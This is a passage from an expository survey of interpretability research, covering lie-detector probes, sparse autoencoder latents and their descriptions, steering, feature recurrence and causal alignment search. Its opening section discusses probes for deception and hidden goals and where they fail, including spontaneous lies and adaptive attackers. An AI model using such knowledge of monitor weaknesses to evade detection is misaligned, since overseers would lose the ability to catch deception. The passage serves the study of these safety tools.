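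Probes can also work on harder targets. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 varied transcripts and distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997. They also got probes to work in a setting where Cooney and colleagues had found them ineffective.

The argument depends on the correlation holding in the cases that matter, and it may not. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector for Llama-3.3-70B with an overall AUROC of 0.98. Nearly all the lies in the test came from models instructed to lie. On the 4% that were spontaneous, the AUROC was only 0.72 for one version of the detector and 0.53 for another. Spontaneous lies are the ones a monitor most needs to catch, but the overall score hid how poorly the detector did on them.

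The correlation between a probe's score and truth can even reverse. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked a model simple sums and told it to put the answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the correct answer, "(13)", broke this rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. A truth probe trained on simple factual statements had an AUROC of 0.07, which means it nearly always gave the wrong answer the higher score. Adding training examples in which following the instructions meant giving a false answer raised the AUROC to 1.00. Like adding negated sentences, this fixes only a problem that researchers already know about.

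People may also try to break the correlation. Kramár and colleagues found that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

A monitor limited to directions that the model uses might be more reliable, because the behaviour would be harder to produce without them. This restriction may reduce accuracy only slightly. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later computation, and median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. Steering with the restricted probes worked much better, but that doesn't show that they would detect deception more reliably in new situations.

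## Sparse autoencoder features whose descriptions do not predict their effects

The names of latents can mislead, as the names of probes can, because researchers usually describe a latent from its top-activating examples. They score these descriptions automatically and often treat a high score as evidence of what the latent means. However, the score only measures how well a description predicts when the latent is active, and a description with a high score can still predict the effects of steering with the latent poorly.

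### How a latent gets its description

Gur-Arieh and colleagues trace the method to 2023, when Steven Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical current version in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For each latent, they collected up to 15 top-activating examples and asked GPT-4o mini for a short description, such as "sentiment terms". They then assembled 100 test passages, half of which activated the latent. A separate GPT-4o mini model read the description and predicted which passages did.

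The score is the share of correct predictions. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives it as

score = (1/M) × Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]

M is the number of passages, yₘ is 1 if passage m activates the latent and 0 if it doesn't, and ŷₘ is the judge's prediction. The bracket equals 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise. If the judge is right about 45 of the 50 passages that activate the latent and 42 of the 50 that don't, the score is 87/100 = 0.87, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

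The score can also be computed for neurons, and it can differ widely between models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an average of 0.866 for neurons in a model built to keep most of its neurons inactive, compared with 0.605 for those in a conventional model that predicts text equally well.

A description can score well without being precise, because the score depends on the test passages. Suppose a latent is active only on mentions of mortgage rates, and its description is "finance". If half the test passages are random and one in 50 of those is about some other financial topic, the judge will make one mistake in 100, and the description will score 0.99 although it is far too broad. If all the passages are random, the test may include none that activate the latent. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but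 is active on only 0.01% of tokens. A random sample may contain neither, in which case it can't test the description.

An average that counts every latent equally can also mislead. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of autoencoders and found that the latents responsible for the largest share of the activity were harder to describe than the rest.

The score depends only on z, the latent's value on each passage, but the latent's effect also depends on d, the direction it contributes to the activation. Two latents with the same values on every passage but different directions would therefore get the same description and the same score, even with better test passages.

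### Bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early test of whether descriptions predict effects. Researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, then gave the model multiple-choice tests. They kept the steering factor between −5 and 5 for the bias tests because the model's general knowledge deteriorated sharply outside that range.

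Some features had the expected effect. Strengthening a feature for anti-abortion views increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with only 3.9% for a feature about immigration. A feature called "gender bias awareness", which was active on discussions of gender bias, raised the model's measured gender bias by 10% and its age bias by 13%.

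A developer might expect less bias from a feature named "awareness". Anthropic points out that its automated labels describe the topic of the texts that activate a feature, but not whether the feature increases or reduces what those texts discuss. The evidence is limited because the study covered 29 features out of millions and the estimates were noisy. The researchers also steered the model while it processed the question, so some of the unexpected effects may have come from a change in how it interpreted the question.

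### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two sides of a latent separately. They first use the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that the latent's direction promotes most. The logit lens skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final step straight to the direction. That step turns an activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

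They then find the token that activates the latent most strongly in each of its top-activating examples, and compute

input score = share of these tokens that are on the list

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steer strongly with the latent. Let r be the rank of the listed token that the model now considers most likely, p its probability, and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Then

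P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

Suppose V is 100,000 and steering raises the probability of "hair" from almost 0 to 0.8, making it the most likely next word. P rises from about 0 to (1 − 1/100,000) × 0.8, so the output score is about 0.8.

One latent in layer 8 was active on "primary" and its variants, with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Strong steering with this latent made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 promoted forms of "hair" and had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With moderate steering, the model continued "She saw" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

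Arad and colleagues scored 6,800 latents from two Gemma-2 models. Input scores tended to be high in the first half of the layers and output scores in the last third, while both were usually low in between. Few latents scored high on both, and those that did often promoted words that commonly accompany the words listed for them. For example, steering with a "contact" latent made the model write "lenses".

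This rarity is partly due to the definition of the input score, which is high only if a latent responds to the same words it promotes. A latent that was active on "she brushed her" and promoted "hair" would have an input score of 0, although "hair comes next" would describe well both when it is active and what it promotes. The output score is also based on a single neutral prompt, but a latent's effect can vary with context.

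The output score is nevertheless useful for choosing which latents to steer with. Arad and colleagues tested it on AxBench, a benchmark that rewards steered text for expressing a concept, reading fluently and following the user's instructions. These are average scores at two layers of Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
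| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to the original result. Compared with their own unfiltered latents, filtering improved results 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. The filtered average also leaves out concepts whose latents fail the filter, while the averages for LoRA and prompting cover the whole benchmark.

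### Descriptions written from a latent's effects

Another response is to improve the description. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways to write one based on the latent's effect on the model's output. The first uses the tokens that the logit lens gives for the latent's direction. The second sets the latent to a high value on random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, a language model turns the list of tokens into a description.

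The researchers tested each description against the latent's inputs and outputs. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent according to the description and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the latent more on average than the other five. In the output test, the researchers steered the model with the latent and, separately, with two randomly chosen latents. A judge then had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

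Descriptions based on top-activating examples usually did better on the input test and worse on the output test. For one group of latents in Gemma-2, the judge picked the right text 49% of the time with these descriptions and 56% of the time with descriptions from the logit lens. Descriptions based on both kinds of evidence worked best, and on Gemma-2 they beat the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests. The improvement on the input test suggests that evidence about what a latent promotes helps the describer identify what activates it.

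Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output descriptions of 100 latents by hand. The descriptions were similar for 41 of them. For 23, the output description was a broader version of the input description, and for another 23, the two described different aspects that made sense together. The descriptions of the other 13 had no clear relation. The true rate of mismatch is probably higher, because the comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests.

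Output descriptions can also help find inputs that activate "dead" latents, which seem never to be active. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts for 1,850 of these latents, based on the words each latent promotes. The prompts activated 62% of the latents from the model's main activations, but only 9% of those from its feed-forward layers.

A newer method that uses evidence from both inputs and outputs has produced descriptions that do predict effects. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) studied features from transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders. They gave a language model five activating texts for each feature and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses. The model labelled features that mainly affect the output as "say X". A language model then grouped related features using only their descriptions, the prompt and the prompt's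 most likely continuations.

The researchers tested this on 100 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the model has to work out an intermediate answer, in this case Texas. The method found a group for the intermediate answer in 97 of the 100 questions. Suppressing that group made the correct final answer less likely, and amplifying it made the correct answer more likely.

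### One latent at several steering strengths

Researchers often check a description by steering with the latent at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show that other strengths can give different results. They studied a latent in Qwen3-1.7B whose top-activating examples were replies like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They then asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and measured how many of its 96 replies at each strength contained a disclaimer:

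| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Adding the latent's direction at +500 (the average length of the activations was about 1,577) made the model take on the voice of a contemplative philosopher, with lines like "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". Words typical of introspection rose from 0.6 to 15.2 per 100 words. The rate of disclaimers did not stay high, as it should have if the latent simply produced them.

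Much of this text was repetitive. A standard check for loops found no problems at +500, but vocabulary variety had fallen to 46% of its normal level. By a stricter measure, only 12 of the 96 replies were intact, compared with 89 without steering. The voice clearly changed, but on Qwen this change is hard to separate from the damage caused by strong steering.

The evidence from Gemma-2-2B is cleaner. Subtracting the direction of a similar "AI self-disclaimer" latent, at a strength of −200, made the model speak as a collective "we" in all 36 replies, compared with 5.6% of replies without steering. The text was almost as varied as usual. The share of replies with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, so most replies contained both a disclaimer and the collective "we". Because this effect came from subtracting the direction, "we" may be Gemma's default when its usual way of talking about itself is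 suppressed, rather than a second meaning of the latent.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tested whether any large change to the activations would have similar effects. In a related experiment, they subtracted the directions of three Qwen latents at once, including the disclaimer latent. Some of the model's recipes kept their layout but lost their content, with placeholders such as "Vc. 100+" instead of quantities. This kind of text appeared in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they subtracted random directions that distorted the activations by about the same amount. Most of the recipes they checked from the random-direction runs still mentioned olive oil or tomatoes.

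The damage therefore depended on the directions as well as the strength, although random directions also reduced the variety of vocabulary by about a third. This control covers the damaged recipes and doesn't show that the contemplative or collective voice is specific to the disclaimer latents.

The study doesn't establish how often descriptions fail in this way. A search through 50 Qwen latents found no other change of voice that was confirmed on inspection. The labels were also based on the models' replies in the experiment, and a broader collection of text might have revealed the latent's contemplative side before any steering.

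### Good descriptions of untrained networks

A description that fails to predict a latent's effect might still show that the model has learned to recognise something. To test this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. They then had a language model describe 100 latents from each autoencoder.

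To score each description, a judge used it to decide whether the tokens marked in a set of passages were the ones that activated the latent. In many cases, especially for larger models, the judge's AUROC was about as high when the model's weights were random as when they were trained. It fell almost to chance only in a control that gave a word a new random vector each time it appeared.

The control suggests that the random models did so well because a network with random weights still treats the same word similarly each time, so a sparse autoencoder can learn a latent for that word. One latent in an untrained Pythia model was active on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical training devices or running shoes. A description that mentions the word will predict this latent's activity well, even though the model hasn't learned what the word means.

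Heap and colleagues did find a difference with another measure, the entropy of a latent's activity across words:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the latent's activity that falls on each word. The entropy is 0 bits if a latent responds to only one word and 2 bits if it responds equally to four. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas, but stayed low in the random models. The description scores did not reflect this difference because a latent that responds to only one word is easy to describe.

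The "trainers" latent would pass the label-based test for the word "trainers", and it activates consistently across very different texts. But the model is untrained and produces gibberish, so the latent can't contribute to writing about trainers. Its description is accurate because the network happened to preserve a regularity in the text.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the trained model unchanged and made part of the autoencoder random. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the latents' directions. In one version, they fixed the directions at random values. In another, they let each direction change but kept its cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle). In a third, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so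 training could hardly affect which texts activated which latent.

When Korznikov and colleagues kept the decoder directions near their random starting points, the average description score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. We would expect this from a score that tests only which inputs activate a latent, because the encoder could still learn when each latent should be active. When they froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

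More surprisingly, some of the autoencoders with random parts also did well on a test of causal effects. The test copies the values of some latents from one city to another, such as from Tokyo to Paris. A successful edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B. "Reconstruction" is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces, and "probing" is how accurately a single latent can detect a concept, with 0.5 being the accuracy of guessing.

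| Autoencoder | Reconstruction | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test involves learning which latents to copy, and many can be copied at once. A large set of latents can together produce the right edit even if none of them means "country" on its own. Success on this test is therefore weak evidence about the meaning of any single latent.

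A direction kept "near random" can still move a good deal toward a useful one. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, it can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with a useful direction at a right angle to that starting point. Unrelated directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions, like the one in this experiment, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But the result doesn't depend entirely on this freedom to move. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine with the starting point to 0.95, which allows a cosine of at most 0.31 with the useful direction, the editing score was still 0.68.

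Artificial activations built from 3,200 known features make it possible to check whether autoencoders recover the right ones. In the more realistic of two versions of this test, four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

A high description score is good evidence about when a latent is active, but it doesn't show that the model learned the concept or that the latent's direction affects the model's output. A researcher making either claim needs to compare the latent with latents from a random network or autoencoder, and to measure the latent's own effect on the output.

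### The case for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders may still find something real, despite the results from both sets of random baselines. Heap and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that they find nothing real, and Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, fully trained autoencoders did better than the versions with random parts by a statistically significant margin in 30 of 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

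The averages also hide some latents that Heap and colleagues found in the trained Pythia model, which responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions. In the random models, latents that responded to a wider range of words tended to have worse descriptions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that its descriptions scored lower on random passages than on a mixture that included top-activating ones, but the learned features still beat the baselines.

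Poor steering results may also come from choosing the wrong latents. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) came close to LoRA's performance on AxBench by using supervision to select and label latents. Even with only the interpretability-based parts of their method, they selected latents that were surprisingly good at producing the labeled concepts. A careful description can therefore help find latents with the right effect.

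With supervision, researchers need labels again, but they can compute the output score of Arad and colleagues without them. They can also search for a latent by its effect and describe it afterwards, as they did with the "toxic persona" latent.

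## Features that fire on consistent inputs but act differently in each context

Arad and colleagues compute their output score from one neutral prompt, so it can't show whether a latent has the same effect after other prompts.

"Consistent" can refer to three properties of a latent. Input consistency means the same kind of text activates the latent. Effect consistency means its activity changes the output in the same way each time. Recurrence means a similar latent appears when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start.

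The consistency-based definition covers only input consistency. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) mentions a latent in Gemma-2-9B that is active on every token after a punctuation mark. It fires on very consistent inputs, but we can't infer from this that it has the same effect after every comma, or that a second autoencoder would contain it.

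### Measuring one latent's effect in many contexts

Hoang and colleagues developed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to measure effect consistency. They applied it to three sparse autoencoders, each with about 65,000 latents, trained on the activations after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

For each prompt on which a latent is active, they rebuild the activation from the autoencoder's directions twice, once with the latent and once without it. They run the model's remaining layers on both versions and subtract the results:

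Δ = output scores without the latent − output scores with it

Δ has one number for each token in the vocabulary. The number is negative if the latent had been raising that token's score. Both versions contain the same reconstruction error, so the difference between them comes only from the latent.

Hoang and colleagues repeat this for up to 64 prompts and scale each Δ to length 1, which leaves only its direction. If vᵢ is the scaled change for prompt i, then

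agreement = average of vᵢ · vₖ over all pairs of different prompts

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "apple" and "car". If removing a latent always lowers the score of "apple", every change v is (−1, 0) and the agreement is 1. If removing it lowers "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another, the changes are (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the agreement is 0. Hoang and colleagues require an agreement of at least 0.80 to say that a latent's effect has a single direction.

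When a latent fails this test, the next step is to look for other patterns in its effects. The effects may lie on one line but point in opposite directions, form a few clusters, or stay within a small number of dimensions. If they spread over many dimensions, the latent's effect is diffuse.

Removing a latent always subtracts some multiple of the same direction from the activation, but the effects can differ between prompts. The later layers combine what remains with the rest of the prompt, so the same subtraction can lower one word's score in one prompt and a different word's score in another.

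### Value-like and pointer-like latents

In programming, a value is a piece of data, and a pointer stores the location of a piece of data. Hoang and colleagues borrow these terms for two kinds of latent. A value-like latent is linked to fixed information. For example, a latent for Paris might matter in a question about France's capital, an essay on European cities or advice on where to holiday. A pointer-like latent supports an operation, such as copying, on whatever the prompt supplies.

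To find value-like latents, the researchers used prompts such as "The city of Paris is located in the country of". They searched for latents that would change the answer from France to Japan when given their values from a similar prompt about Tokyo, without changing what the model represents about the city's language or continent.

For pointer-like latents, they used four tasks in which the answer depends on the prompt:

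- The words "attorney impair georgia all berry" appear among other random words, followed by "enlarged". When the same five words appear again, the model should answer "enlarged".
- The prompt links the words "produce" and "smell" to the label "find". When both words appear among irrelevant ones, the model should answer "find".
- Earlier examples in the prompt state a rule in invented words, "Every storpist is a stopin". The prompt then says that Siomdu is a storpist and begins the rule again, and the model should complete "Every storpist is a" with "stopin".
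- The prompt gives some English words with their German translations. The model should then translate "apple" as "Apfel".

The translation task is a mixed case, because the model also has to know German.

The researchers kept only latents that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples, and about as often within nearly every group of similar prompts, so every pointer-like latent had high input consistency. Each combination of task and autoencoder had between 4 and 78 pointer-like latents.

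These latents also affected the answers. In one autoencoder, removing all nine latents for the label task cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Four of that autoencoder's five latents for the copying task were among the nine, so some latents seem to support more than one task.

The table shows how consistent the effects of individual latents were. The autoencoders differ in how they keep most latents at zero. ReLU autoencoders use a penalty, TopK autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the most active latents, and Matryoshka autoencoders are a variant of TopK.

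| Latents | Number tested | Single direction | Low-dimensional | Diffuse | No pattern identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all autoencoders | 239 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 31.0% | 66.5% |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 0.1% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 61.7% |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 1.2% | 36.3% | 23.7% | 37.8% |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 0.3% | 30.3% | 25.8% | 43.4% |

The first row counts a latent once for each task that selected it. In each of the other rows, fewer than 1% of the latents had effects that went in opposite directions or fell into clusters.

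Diffuse effects make sense for pointer-like latents, since copying "apple" and copying "car" require changes to different words. It is more surprising that only 25 of the 10,632 value-like latents had an effect with a single direction, because we might expect a latent for France to affect the same words every time. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing such a latent could raise the scores of other countries after one prompt and the scores of words related to other languages after another.

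Low-dimensional effects were much more common among the value-like latents, but part of this difference may come from the method. The tests allow subspaces of up to eight dimensions, and a value-like latent needed effects on only eight prompts to qualify. Eight effects span at most eight dimensions, even if they are unrelated. The pointer-like latents were active on nearly every example, so they could provide the full 64 effects. The value-like prompts were also all about cities and countries, which may have limited how much the effects varied.

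Another reason for caution is that a large share of the features had no identified pattern, and failing every test isn't evidence that a feature's effect is diffuse. All the results also come from one layer of one fairly small model.

### What a pointer-like latent means

The causal-role definition compares a measure of the output, y, with and without an intervention. For a pointer-like latent, the result depends on what y measures.

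Suppose a copying latent promotes whichever word followed last time. Removing it lowers the score of "apple" by 2 when "apple" is the word to copy, and lowers the score of "car" by 2 when "car" is the word to copy. If we measure the effect on the score of "apple", it is −2 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. If we measure the effect on the score of the word to copy, it is −2 on both. The latent performs the same operation on both prompts, even though it affects different words.

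A causal-role definition therefore needs to specify the level of description at which the role stays the same. Almost any role looks constant if it is described vaguely enough. "Helps the model answer correctly" would fit most useful latents, so it is not very informative about any of them. A better description makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Suppose the latent is described as promoting the word that followed last time. If a researcher changes "enlarged" to "window" in the earlier passage, removing the latent should lower the score of "window".

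A diffuse effect alone does not show that a latent is a pointer, because a latent with many unrelated side effects would also have one. The accuracy results show that the selected latents matter as a group, but not that any single one is a pointer, since some may only respond to the format of the prompt. A test like the one with "window" would help to distinguish these possibilities.

The same problem could arise in a search for goals. A latent that made a model pursue whatever goal its instructions gave might always play the same role but affect the model's output very differently depending on the goal. A researcher who looked only for latents with a fixed effect on the output could miss it.

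### Recurrence across training runs

An autoencoder's weights start at random values set by a number called the random seed. If its latents are the units the model really uses, a different seed should give much the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with two autoencoders for Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each had about 33,000 latents, and both were trained on the same data in the same order.

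Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose matched those in one autoencoder one-to-one with those in the other, choosing the pairs that maximized the average cosine similarity between their directions. They did this once with the decoder directions and once with the encoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same match both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

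Only 42% of the latents met this standard, compared with 30% in a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some latents without a counterpart still had accurate descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.10. A researcher who had trained only that other autoencoder might never have found a latent for these abbreviations.

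Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 to estimate how often each latent recurs. Using only decoder directions and the same threshold of 0.7, they found that about 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% recurred in at most 5%. This standard is looser than Paulo and Belrose's, which also requires the encoder directions to match.

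The unstable latents, those that almost never recurred, were active less often than the stable ones and tended to respond to superficial features of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable latents. Removing unstable latents also harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

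The unstable latents were not just noise, because together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions differed. To check that this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in the same two-dimensional plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but latents for the features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

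Recurrence can also help distinguish a trained model from a random one, even if description scores don't. When the researchers gave GPT-2 random weights, few latents recurred reliably, although their descriptions could still score well.

### Consistency as a standard

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that researchers should routinely report how well their latents recur. Otherwise, other groups may be unable to reproduce a finding about a latent, and researchers have to interpret the whole dictionary again after each training run. The proposed measure pairs the latents of two autoencoders in the best possible way and averages the size of their cosines:

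consistency = (1/n) × Σ |cosine of pair i|

Here n is the number of pairs. For three pairs with cosines of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55, the consistency is 2.40/3 = 0.80. Song and colleagues reached about 0.80 with TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M and take this as evidence that high consistency is achievable. An average of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the latents recur.

The average cosine between a latent and its partner also varied widely with how often the latent was active, from 0.964 for the most frequently active latents to 0.514 for the rarest. A latent for some rare but dangerous behaviour may therefore be among the least likely to recur, which matters for safety research.

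Song and colleagues also checked whether latents with similar directions had similar meanings. A language model rated how similar the descriptions of paired latents were on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.28 for pairs with a cosine above about 0.58 and 1.71 for the pairs with the lowest cosines.

Low consistency doesn't always mean the latents are wrong. In another experiment, Song and colleagues trained autoencoders with 160 latents on artificial data made from 80 known features. The latents matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but consistency between runs was only 0.77. With more latents than features, each run could learn a different set of near-copies of the features.

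It is also unclear which type of autoencoder is most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than ReLU, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that ReLU gave more stable latents, but less accurate reconstructions. The studies used different models and measures, and Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave each type its highest consistency.

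Even when a latent recurs in another training run, its counterpart there may have a different effect. Li (2026) tested this on two vision models in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li removed a latent, separately removed its counterpart, and compared how the model's output changed. The pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

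Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the autoencoder. Some of the failures were poor matches. Among pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7, between 59% and 89% passed. Two latents can add nearly the same direction but be active on different parts of an image or with different strengths, so a researcher who edits a model needs to compare their effects as well as their directions.

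### Distinct units and human categories

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, use "stability" for a different property, which is how easily we can tell apart the units within one dictionary. Let μ be the greatest similarity between any two directions, and K the largest number of latents active at once. If

μ < 1/(2K − 1)

then no activation has two different decompositions into K or fewer of the directions. With K = 3, for example, every similarity must be below 0.2. The stability score is roughly the largest share of pairs and activations for which this condition holds. A high score doesn't show that another training run would produce the same dictionary.

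Hu and colleagues compared this score with a measure of whether each latent has a single meaning. They sampled latents from each autoencoder, took up to ten inputs that activated each one, and found the largest group of inputs with a common meaning. If that group contained eight of the ten inputs, the latent scored 0.8. Across 40 combinations of data set, model and type of autoencoder, the two measures had a Spearman correlation of 0.71, so combinations that ranked high on one usually ranked high on the other.

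The correlation is across whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show that the more distinct latents within an autoencoder have clearer meanings. The measure of meaning is based only on what activates a latent, not on the latent's effects.

A latent with a single meaning may still not match a human category. Hu and colleagues compared latents with HowNet, a database in which experts break concepts into 2,540 basic units of meaning. They tested the 2,135 units that apply to at least two entries and found that only about 1% closely matched a single latent. Most required a combination of more than six. So a researcher looking for one latent per human concept would usually find only part of the concept.

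## Causal tests that find features the model does not have

A dictionary may contain no single latent for the concept a researcher cares about. The researcher can instead hypothesize how the model does a task, then search the activations for a direction that behaves as the hypothesis requires. This approach is based on the theory of causal abstraction. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present the theory as a foundation for finding understandable algorithms that faithfully simplify a network.

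Causal abstraction is the strictest form of the causal-role definition. It requires a feature to change the output in the specific way a stated algorithm predicts. But a search can find something that passes this test even when the model has no such feature.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

The researcher first writes down an algorithm with a named intermediate variable, then chooses an alignment map, which specifies the part of the network's activation that holds the variable. The test, called an interchange intervention, uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base but gives the variable the value it has for the source, and does the same in the network with the aligned part of the activation. The algorithm and the network should then give the same output, and interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which they do. *Everything,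 Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means that all the interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and the network.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the test with a tiny network that computes "p and q". The inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false, and the network has two hidden units:

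h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero, which is correct for all four inputs. Suppose we guess that h₁ holds p, and we test this with p = 0, q = 1 as the base input and p = 1, q = 1 as the source input. In the algorithm, copying p from the source into the base gives "true and true", which is true. In the network, copying h₁ from the source into the base gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the output is "false" and the test fails.

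The guess is wrong because the hidden units hold p and q rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, the first coordinate is exactly p. If we copy that coordinate and then restore the rotation, we get h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The sum is now 0.08, and the network outputs "true", as the algorithm does.

### Distributed alignment search

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns it from examples:

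1. The researcher picks a layer and a token, and decides how many coordinates the variable will get. The other coordinates hold everything else, including activity that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as irrelevant to the behaviour.
2. The researcher runs the network on a base and a source, and rotates both activations. The rotation is random at first.
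3. The researcher copies the variable's coordinates from the source into the base, reverses the rotation, and runs the remaining layers.
4. Training adjusts the rotation to make the algorithm's answer for the same swap more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. After many pairs, the researcher measures interchange accuracy on new ones.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues reached 100% on a network that receives four objects and reports whether "the first two match" and "the last two match" are both true or both false. They also reached 100% on a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". In the language model, the search seemed to have found a variable for "the first word implies the second". Closer analysis showed that, despite the perfect score, this variable consisted of separate representations of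 the two words, with no representation of the relation between them.

The search also selects a direction only for its effect after a swap, without testing whether the network produces that effect in the same way when nobody intervenes.

### Dormant pathways

A swap along a direction can work only if the base and the source have different values along that direction and changing the value can affect the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that these two properties can come from unrelated parts of the activation. One part is disconnected: it differs between the inputs, but no later layer uses it. The other part is dormant: it could change the output, but it has the same value on all ordinary inputs.

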